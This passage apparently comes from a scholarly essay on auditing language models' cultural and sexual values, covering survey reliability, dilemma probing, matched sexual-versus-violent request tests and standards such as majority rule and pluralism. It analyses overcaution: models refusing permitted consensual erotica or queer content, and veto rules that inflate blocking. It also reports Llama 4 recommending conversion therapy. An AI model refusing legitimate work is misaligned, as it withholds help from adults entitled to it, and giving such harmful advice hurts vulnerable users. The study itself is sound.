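Abortion was the least reliable question of all, with a median ratio of 1.38. The other sexual item, homosexuality, was the third most reliable, at 0.57, largely because several models always answered 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, changed its answer on homosexuality with most of the rewordings, so an auditor has to check each model separately.

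The ratio has a weakness in a cultural audit because it divides by the spread between models, not between countries. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer, even small variation across wordings would produce a high ratio, although every model might be close to Sweden and far from Nigeria. On homosexuality, national averages in the World Values Survey have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points on the ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers varied by 1.23 points across wordings, which is small enough to distinguish Sweden from Nigeria but not from Spain.

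Nguyen and Ahmad advise leaving out any item with a ratio above 1, which would remove about four of the ten for a typical model. This could do more harm than good, because different models would lose different items, and the worked example shows that changing the items can easily change which country is closest. It seems better to keep unreliable items and show their wide ranges.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability with even smaller changes. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the models give the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

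The questions covered many subjects on which countries differ little. The equivalent figure for homosexuality is about 0.23, twice as large, so the same variation matters less there. The criticism applies most to precise rankings and to items such as abortion, and less to the broad finding that many models are far more accepting of homosexuality than most of the world's population.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural traits predict the rest. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six general dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy, then tried to reproduce the groups from one or two dimensions. The match was close to chance, both for real people and for models imitating them. An auditor therefore can't infer a model's sexual norms from a "Western" score on individualism and has to ask it about sex directly.

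The method of generating replies can reverse a finding. Libovický asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and measured the squared difference between their average answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between human populations, this difference ranged from 0.009 for Americans and Britons to 0.069 for Germans and Iranians. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning first and chose its words with some randomness, its difference from Americans was 0.022, about the same as between Western countries. When it explained its reasoning first but always chose the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, more than twice that between Germans and Iranians.

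Libovický favours the first method because people normally use chat models that way. This is a sensible rule for an audit, but the result then applies only to particular settings, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

### Scenarios in place of survey questions

One reply to these criticisms is to give models decisions to make instead of asking for their opinions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turned the ten map questions into 600 short dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, instead of answering a question about the importance of religion, the model has to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

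The model must choose option A or option B. The researchers did not wait for it to write a letter. They read the raw scores that it gave to each letter, a for the secular or tolerant option and b for the other, and converted them into a probability:

score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The researchers shuffled the order of the options so that a preference for the letter A would not look like a value. The method gives a graded result from a single run, and the model cannot refuse. This was an advantage because, when asked directly, one of their three small models refused as many as 30 per cent of the items, and another answered 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40 per cent of its answers.

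A dilemma is only useful if it measures the same attitude as the survey question. To check this, Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 people in Vietnam. For six of the ten topics, people's survey answers predicted their choices in the matching dilemmas on at least one of two statistical tests. The result was clearest for homosexuality, which passed both tests with a correlation of 0.57. Abortion passed one test but had a correlation of only 0.07 on the other. The six include trust, but its correlation was −0.30, which would mean that more trusting people chose the trusting option less often. Unless that reflects how the researchers coded the answers, five of ten is the fairer count. This gives some support for using dilemmas about homosexuality, at least in Vietnam, and much less for using the others.

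In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on a larger scale. They gave ten American and Chinese models a standard questionnaire about ten general values, such as tradition and security. They then gave the models 3,000 situations from people seeking advice on Reddit and had them choose between actions that each expressed one of the values. Rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3 per cent on average but the choices by only 2.5 per cent, so the choices are the steadier measurement.

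The questionnaire and the choice task also measured different things. A model's questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.32 with its choices, and the correlation was 0.41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks. Any two models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more, whichever country the models came from.

This agreement may reflect the options more than the models' values. The Americans' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models' choices, although individual Americans differed enormously from one another. If some actions are simply better advice, most people and every model will pick them, and the test will reveal little about culture. Before testing models on dilemmas about sex, an auditor should check that people in Stockholm and Lagos answer them differently.

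Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent bias. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it valued lives in one country above lives in another. When given four possible answers, none of them neutral, it appeared to rank the countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that every time. Similarly, an auditor who removed Pew's option "not a moral issue" could make a model appear disapproving.

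*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, from direct comparisons of the values and from dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers in the direct comparisons but not in the dilemmas, the two rankings agreed much better than when they could give none. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, probably because the neutral option removed comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, many models chose them so often that the agreement fell to around zero or below.

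It makes sense to ask each question both with and without a neutral option. Including the option shows how often the model takes a side on, say, casual sex, and removing it shows which way the model leans when it has to choose. Reporting only the forced choices would make a model that nearly always declines to judge look strongly liberal or conservative.

### Do the answers fit together as people's do?

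A model can match a country's answers to each question taken separately and still combine them in ways few people there would. In most populations, some attitudes go together. A person who wants religion to have a larger public role, for instance, is more likely than others to think that mothers of young children should stay at home.

Libovický therefore calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once across people and once across a model's repeated runs, and measured the overall difference between the two tables of correlations. This "self-correlation distance" was between 0.64 and 0.95 for pairs of countries and between about 1.1 and 2.1 for models. The Mistral setting that came closest to the American averages still scored 1.62, and its answers predicted one another much better than people's answers do.

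The method may exaggerate this rigidity. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so its earlier answers were part of the text it was continuing. One religious answer could have made later religious answers more likely.

Williams and colleagues avoided that problem by asking every question separately, 500 times. They had a small model, Phi-3, answer as members of ten groups, including Germans, Americans, women, older people and conservatives. In one version they described the group in the prompt, and in the other, called OpinionGPT, they used copies of the model that earlier researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. They checked whether groups that scored higher on one survey question also scored higher on the questions that should correlate with it.

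The correlation between the simulated pattern and the real one was 0.16 for the prompts and 0.09 for OpinionGPT. Two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain these low correlations. OpinionGPT matched individual questions better than the prompts did, despite its lower correlation on the pattern.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If a company wants to replace survey respondents with simulated Nigerians, a model that can't reproduce the link between religion and sexual attitudes will give misleading results. If the question is what the model itself tells users about homosexuality, the pattern across repeated runs matters far less, because a single assistant's random variation doesn't need to resemble the differences between citizens.

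### A matched test of conduct

None of these refinements tests what a model does. A model's answer about what someone should do in a dilemma involving a gay colleague doesn't show whether it would write a love scene for two men. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection about safety tests in general. It also points to the gap between what people say on questionnaires and what they do, which psychologists have had to develop special methods to handle.

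Existing tests of models' conduct mostly compare requests for erotic writing with requests for help committing violent crimes. A better test would pair each sexual request with a violent one that matches it on everything else that could justify a refusal.

| Feature to match | Sexual request | Violent request |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | from a kiss to full physical detail | from a shove to full physical detail |
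| Consent | two willing adults | two willing boxers |
| Fictional setting | a chapter of a present-day novel | a chapter of a present-day novel |
| Legality | legal act, legal to describe | legal act, legal to describe |

Consent is the hardest feature to match between sexual and violent scenes, because most fictional violence has an unwilling victim. The auditor should therefore include a murder scene at each level of detail. If the model writes the murder but refuses a sex scene between a married couple, concern about consent can't explain the refusal. The test should exclude scenes with minors or real people, because there are good reasons unrelated to purity for refusing them.

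The violent and sexual scenes being compared need to match in period and genre as well as in being fictional. Yu and colleagues suggest that models treat the violence in classics such as *War and Peace* as historically instructive. A model might therefore accept a battle set in 1812 but refuse an equally graphic bedroom scene set today, and the difference would partly reflect the historical setting.

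Lai has already graded romantic requests into four levels of explicitness, and included eight educational questions for contrast. There is no equivalent scale for violence. Borrowing one from a moderation tool would be risky, because such scales have norms built into them. *BingoGuard* (2025), a set of moderation tools with four levels of risk, puts descriptions of sexual desire or pleasure at level 3, "high risk of harm". Its top level includes both detailed instructions for sexual acts and graphic sexual enslavement. An auditor who used this scale to match scenes would be assuming from the start that consensual sex becomes more harmful as the description becomes more detailed.

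Raters in several countries should set the levels instead. They would read a sample passage for each request, rate how much physical detail it contains, and say whether an AI system should write it for an adult who asks. The auditor would use the ratings of detail to match the pairs. These ratings should vary less between countries than judgements of severity do, and the auditor can drop pairs on which raters disagree. The raters' views on what an AI system should write would provide the human benchmark that existing surveys lack.

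Within the sexual requests, the auditor can then change one detail at a time. The couple in the same scene could be married, unmarried or having an affair, and could be a man and a woman, two women or two men. The auditor could compare how often the model writes each version with how it rates the same acts in the surveys. A model that rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 but writes the scene less often for two men than for a man and a woman would be applying different norms in its opinions and its writing.

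The test also needs requests that almost no one would want a model to refuse. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply moderation policies, lists several borderline examples, including plain-language material on contraception, a sexual health lesson for a high school, and an intimate scene between adults that is sensual but not pornographic. Refusing these would suggest that a model reacts crudely to the subject of sex.

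Raters who don't know which model wrote a reply should classify it by its content as full compliance, softened content, a lecture, or refusal. A toned-down scene counts as softened even if the reply doesn't mention the change. The auditor should also record whether a separate filter blocked the request, and whether the test used a company's website or its developer interface.

To compare the model with people, the auditor can start with a gap:

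gap = share of violent requests fulfilled − share of matched sexual requests fulfilled

In a hypothetical audit, a model fulfils 90 per cent of the violent requests and 40 per cent of the sexual ones, a gap of 50 points. In country A, 75 per cent of raters would allow the typical violent scene and 80 per cent the typical sexual one, a gap of −5. In country B, the figures are 70 and 25 per cent, a gap of 45. The model's behaviour is therefore closer to country B's norms, even if its survey answers are closer to country A's. A model that is equally cautious about everything would have a gap near zero, so the gap distinguishes strictness about sex from general caution.

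The gap still compares one model's replies with the views of a divided public, so it helps to also measure the percentage of requests on which the model does what most raters in a country would want. Both measures need many different pairs, because with only 25 sexual prompts, as in Li and colleagues' study, one changed reply moves the rate by four percentage points.

### Testing models against their written rules

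A matched test can show that a model is stricter about sex than about violence. The auditor then has to compare the model's replies with the developer's rules to find out whether those rules are responsible.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this at scale. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values, which resulted in more than 410,000 requests overall.

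Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to the requests. Another model scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using three models from different companies as judges. In a random sample, all five models broke or arguably broke the rules on 1.1 per cent of requests. Among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 per cent. Looking for disagreement between models with the same rules is therefore an easy way to find where those rules conflict or are unclear. In one of the study's examples, the rule to assume good intentions was a reason to answer a request, while the safety rules were a reason to refuse it.

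The judges often disagreed as well. Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem in 48 per cent of 5,000 replies, and OpenAI's o3 in 36 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the rules, so a compliance rate from a single judge model partly depends on how that model interprets them.

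The study did not report results for erotica, but an auditor could apply its method to rules on erotica. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, for example, made the same exceptions for erotica and extreme gore, including one for creative work. The auditor would write sample requests from novelists, some clearly within the creative exception, some clearly outside it, and some in between.

If the models write the gore but refuse sex scenes that the exception covers, the difference does not come from the written rule and more likely comes from the preference data or a filter. If they refuse only what the rule forbids, the rule is enough to explain the refusals. Wide disagreement in the third group would show that the rule leaves the decision to whatever norms the model has already learned. People from several countries should check a sample of the verdicts, because a judge model may have learned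 the same reluctance about sex as the model it is judging.

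## When is a measured skew a fault?

An audit might find that a model's answers about homosexuality are close to Sweden's and far from Nigeria's. Calling this a bias requires a standard for where the answers should have been. Johnson wants evaluations to describe the values a model expresses without prescribing them. A researcher can stop at that description, but a developer also has to choose how the model behaves.

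Two invented users help test the possible standards. Emeka is a gay man in Nigeria, where 96 per cent of adults call homosexuality unacceptable. He asks whether his relationship is wrong and how to tell his parents. Aiko is an adult in Japan, where 20 per cent of adults call viewing pornography unacceptable. She asks for an explicit story about two consenting adults.

| Standard | Reply to Emeka | Reply to Aiko |
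|---|---|---|
| World average | acceptance or disapproval, depending on the survey | roughly an even split |
| User's country | condemnation | the story |
| User's own values | support, if he accepts his sexuality | the story |
| Rights and expert evidence | practical help, no false medical claims | little guidance |
| Neutrality | no verdict, perhaps practical help | no neutral option |

### Five standards

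The world average is hard to determine. In the median country of Pew's 2025 survey, 28 per cent of adults disapproved of homosexuality, yet World Values Survey respondents gave it an average of only about 3.6 out of 10. The average also depends on whether we weight India as one country or by its population of more than a billion. Adding ten countries to Pew's sample would change the average too, without changing anything about Emeka's relationship.

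A model that follows the majority in the user's country serves Aiko and fails Emeka. The results could reverse if Emeka lived in Sweden, where the majority would support a gay man, and Aiko lived in Nigeria, where the majority would deny her erotica. Majority rule therefore protects people who happen to agree with their neighbours. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) identifies part of the problem. People have preferences about how others behave, including sexually, and a system that automatically counts these preferences can restrict other people's freedom. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats preferences as evidence about what a model should do, but not as the final standard.

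In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed how awkward such preferences are. He held that people should be free to sleep on their backs or bellies, whatever a nosey majority wants. His best-known example concerns *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. Econlib, an economics website, explains it through two men, Prude and Lewd, and three outcomes: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

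1. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than leave it to Lewd.
2. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would sooner read it himself than have nobody read it.
3. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody" beats "Prude" and "Lewd" beats "nobody".
4. Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so a rule that respects unanimous preferences must rank them that way.

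The result is a circle in which every outcome loses to another. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback, concludes that no democratic method can respect every user's private preferences, and recommends models for narrower groups.

The conclusion is a little too strong. Sen proved that no rule works for every possible set of preferences, but some real sets may cause no conflict. A chat model also doesn't have to choose one outcome for everybody, since it can write Aiko's story without sending it to her neighbours. The circle disappears if the rule ignores each man's wishes about what the other reads.

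A model that followed each user's own values would serve both Emeka and Aiko, but it would do worse when the consequences fall on someone other than the user. *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* (Ellerton, 2026) describes a report in which GLAAD, an American LGBTQ organisation, says that Meta's Llama 4 recommended "conversion therapy" to the parent of a child who had just come out. Some parents would welcome that answer, but the child would undergo a treatment that medical organisations consider ineffective and unsafe.

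People can also absorb the judgements that hurt them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to expect very little. If Emeka has learned to think of himself as sick and asks the model to confirm it, agreeing would respect his stated view but leave him worse off.

Human rights offer a firmer basis for helping Emeka. The same work finds support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, with protection from physical violence at their core. That gives a model reason to warn him about legal and physical danger. Human rights are less useful to Aiko, because they mainly govern how states treat people and don't oblige a company to write erotica.

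Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, prefer a fixed "floor", which requires a model to solve the user's problem competently within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The model should adapt to local values only above that floor. They estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where the majority rejects homosexuality. A model that followed those majorities might treat same-sex attraction as an illness, so Kazeev and Phan think developers have to overrule some majorities openly.

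Kazeev and Phan's floor would stop a model from telling Emeka that he is ill, because that is false, but it might not stop a model from calling his relationship a sin. They leave questions to local values when no external test can settle them, and no such test exists for sin. They could reply that condemnation is bad advice for a man who wants to talk to his parents, but that reply again relies on Emeka's own values, because they measure competence against the user's goal. They use "lawfulness" to mean predictable rules, not obedience to every statute, so a model may help Emeka even where consensual same-sex acts are crimes, as they still were in 67 countries in 2023. But lawfulness in this sense doesn't clearly require the model to help him.

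Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality, partly because taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. They warn that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A model could still decline to judge Emeka's relationship while telling him about the law and about people who could help. With Aiko, it can stay neutral about whether pornography is wrong, but it must still either write the story or refuse, and opponents of erotica would want it to refuse.

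A developer can use different standards for different tasks. Accuracy is the right test when Emeka asks what other Nigerians believe, but his safety and aims should count for more when he asks for advice. For Aiko, it matters whether the story would harm anyone and what she would lose if the model refused.

### Can one model serve people who disagree?

Pluralists think the mistake is to look for a single set of values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three alternatives:

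- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add limits, for example on safety.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

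Presenting several views suits a question about a moral controversy. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to answer like this. Such an answer would be useful if Emeka wanted to understand the arguments within his church. But if he only wants to know how to start a conversation with his parents, he doesn't need the case against his relationship, which he has probably heard many times.

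Sorensen and colleagues accept that the method can create false balance, and suggest that models state how much support each view has. In Nigeria that would mean labelling condemnation as the view of 96 per cent. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes a version that depends less on how many people hold each view, in which a model should keep a real conflict of values visible, hold its position under pressure, and change it for reasons rather than to please the user.

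*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both adapting to a culture and adapting to an individual as steering. These practices are very different, and for Emeka they lead to opposite replies.

Critics usually object that cultural steering stereotypes people by nationality, and its developers largely agree. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that national averages can hide minorities, and gives less weight to extreme preferences. That weighting may not help Emeka, because a view that 96 per cent of people hold isn't extreme by national standards.

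The method in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) steers a model with simulated personas built from World Values Survey data, and penalises changes that harm any one of them. The paper suggests a stricter limit to protect the worst-affected persona, and rules out inferring anyone's values from their nationality. But each persona represents an age group or the whole country. None represents gay Nigerians, so even the stricter limit could miss the harm to Emeka.

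Letting users state their own values avoids the stereotype, but Emeka would then have to put his sexuality in writing in a country where that could be dangerous. The model therefore has to treat him decently before he tells it anything about himself.

Matching a population's distribution of opinions makes least sense for advice. If the model copied Nigerian opinion, it would condemn Emeka in 96 conversations out of 100. If it copied Japanese opinion, it might refuse Aiko's story one time in five, at random. Sorensen and colleagues propose this matching mainly for simulating populations, and concede that it repeats common views even when they are harmful. They also found that chat training usually makes models match populations less closely. For one Gemma model, the distance from American survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change makes the model worse at simulating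 survey respondents, but not necessarily worse at giving advice.

Training can disadvantage minorities even when nobody decides to follow the majority. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which training on pooled human feedback gave minority groups too little weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for its role. A fiction service for adults could then write Aiko's story while a school tutor declined. Kazeev and Phan object that when people with harmful values negotiate the norms, the process can endorse those values. For example, norms agreed on by Nigerians could easily leave Emeka without any help.

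### If one group objects

A developer might try to protect minorities by giving every group a veto. Saakyan and colleagues come close to this when they count an item as wrongly passed if exactly one cultural group would call it unsafe, though they use the count to argue for more diverse raters, not for automatic blocking. The count includes harmful text that gets through but not harmless text that a model withholds.

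A similar rule has appeared in constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies against written principles. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) quotes a principle that favours the reply a "non-western audience" would be least likely to find harmful or offensive. The principle treats most of humanity as one audience, and when the choice is between writing erotica and refusing, it will usually favour the refusal.

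A small invented example shows what happens when a developer blocks anything that any group calls unsafe.

| Text | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a named person | objects | objects | objects |
| Sermon calling homosexuality a sin | objects | | |
| Explicit love scene between adults | | objects | objects |
| Advice for a gay couple | | | objects |
| Leaflet on washing hands | | | |

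With group A alone, the model blocks two of the five texts. Adding group B raises this to three, and adding group C raises it to four. The blocked texts are the union of the groups' objections:

blocked = A ∪ B ∪ C

If a text is blocked whenever any group objects to it, adding a group can increase the share of texts blocked but never reduce it, because no group can overrule another's objection. If each group independently objected to 10 per cent of texts, the share blocked by n groups would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34 per cent for four groups and 88 per cent for twenty. Real objections overlap more than independent ones would, so the share would grow more slowly.

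The rule favours secular objectors as well as conservatives. In Davani and colleagues' set of social media comments, 126 of the 485 culturally sensitive items drew objections only from secular, self-expressive countries. The rule therefore denies the devout their sermon as well as denying the gay couple their advice.

To count over-restriction as well, the developer needs to ask raters a second question: would it be wrong to refuse this to an adult who asks? Refusing can do serious harm. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious health answers are themselves dangerous, and Ellerton reports that automated systems often block legitimate queer content.

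Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" method that could weigh the harm of writing something against the harm of refusing. Each member scores every possible reply, and a formula combines the scores. Suppose group A gives Aiko's story 4 and a refusal −3, while group C gives the story −2 and a refusal 0. The story averages 1 and the refusal −1.5, so the model writes the story. Judging each reply by its lowest score, to protect the worst-off group, gives the same result because −2 is better than −3. If group C gave the story −5, the model would still write it under the averaging rule but would refuse under the worst-off rule. With this method, adding a group can move the decision in either direction.

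One rater's −5 may be another's −2, so the scores would need careful interpretation. Raters should also say whether they object to receiving a text themselves or to anyone else having it. The first objection is a reason to give them a setting that turns such content off. An objection to others having the text should carry much less weight unless the rater can point to harm, as with a sexual story about a real classmate.

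### Liberal defaults, imposition and restraint

Defenders of liberal defaults can argue that if the model writes Aiko's story, nobody else has to read it, but if it refuses, she loses the choice. Supporting Emeka likewise leaves his neighbours free to live by their own beliefs. This position doesn't require indifference between values. According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin and his followers accepted that many values conflict but consistently rejected relativism.

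Critics reply that putting individual choice first is a contestable value. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia seem to prioritise collective rights, cultural self-determination and the protection of historically marginalised communities. Nigerians have had almost no say in how American companies train their models, and they can reasonably resent a foreign chatbot that corrects their sexual ethics without being asked.

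The complaint is weaker against a model that helps Emeka when he asks, because he is Nigerian too, and gay Nigerians are a marginalised community. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* takes the danger of imposing one moral doctrine seriously, but denies that whoever governs a territory may decide how people use AI there.

A government's demands can also differ from its people's values. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell a user that a question about gay rights breaks the law. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises to disclose legally required omissions and not to let localisation change the substance of facts. Disclosure wouldn't answer Emeka's question, but he would at least know to look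 elsewhere.

People who defend sexual restraint often argue from harm. Some feminist critics say that treating sex as recreation mainly benefits men, that formal consent can hide exploitation in pornography, and that pornography is associated with sexual violence. A written story has no performers, so the argument about exploitation doesn't apply to Aiko's request. The concern that readers learn what to want from such material does apply, and would justify research on the effects of AI erotica. On its own, it is a weak reason to refuse adults' requests for erotica, unless the developer applies the same test to violent fiction.

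Religious defenders may add that lust damages the soul, marriage and the wider community, whether or not anyone complains. A developer can't test the spiritual claim and shouldn't impose it on Aiko. But believers also use the model. If an engaged couple ask for help in waiting until marriage, the model should help them without hinting that they are repressed. If it supported Emeka but patronised this couple, its skew would be a fault, even if its answers matched what most people in its developer's country think of chastity.
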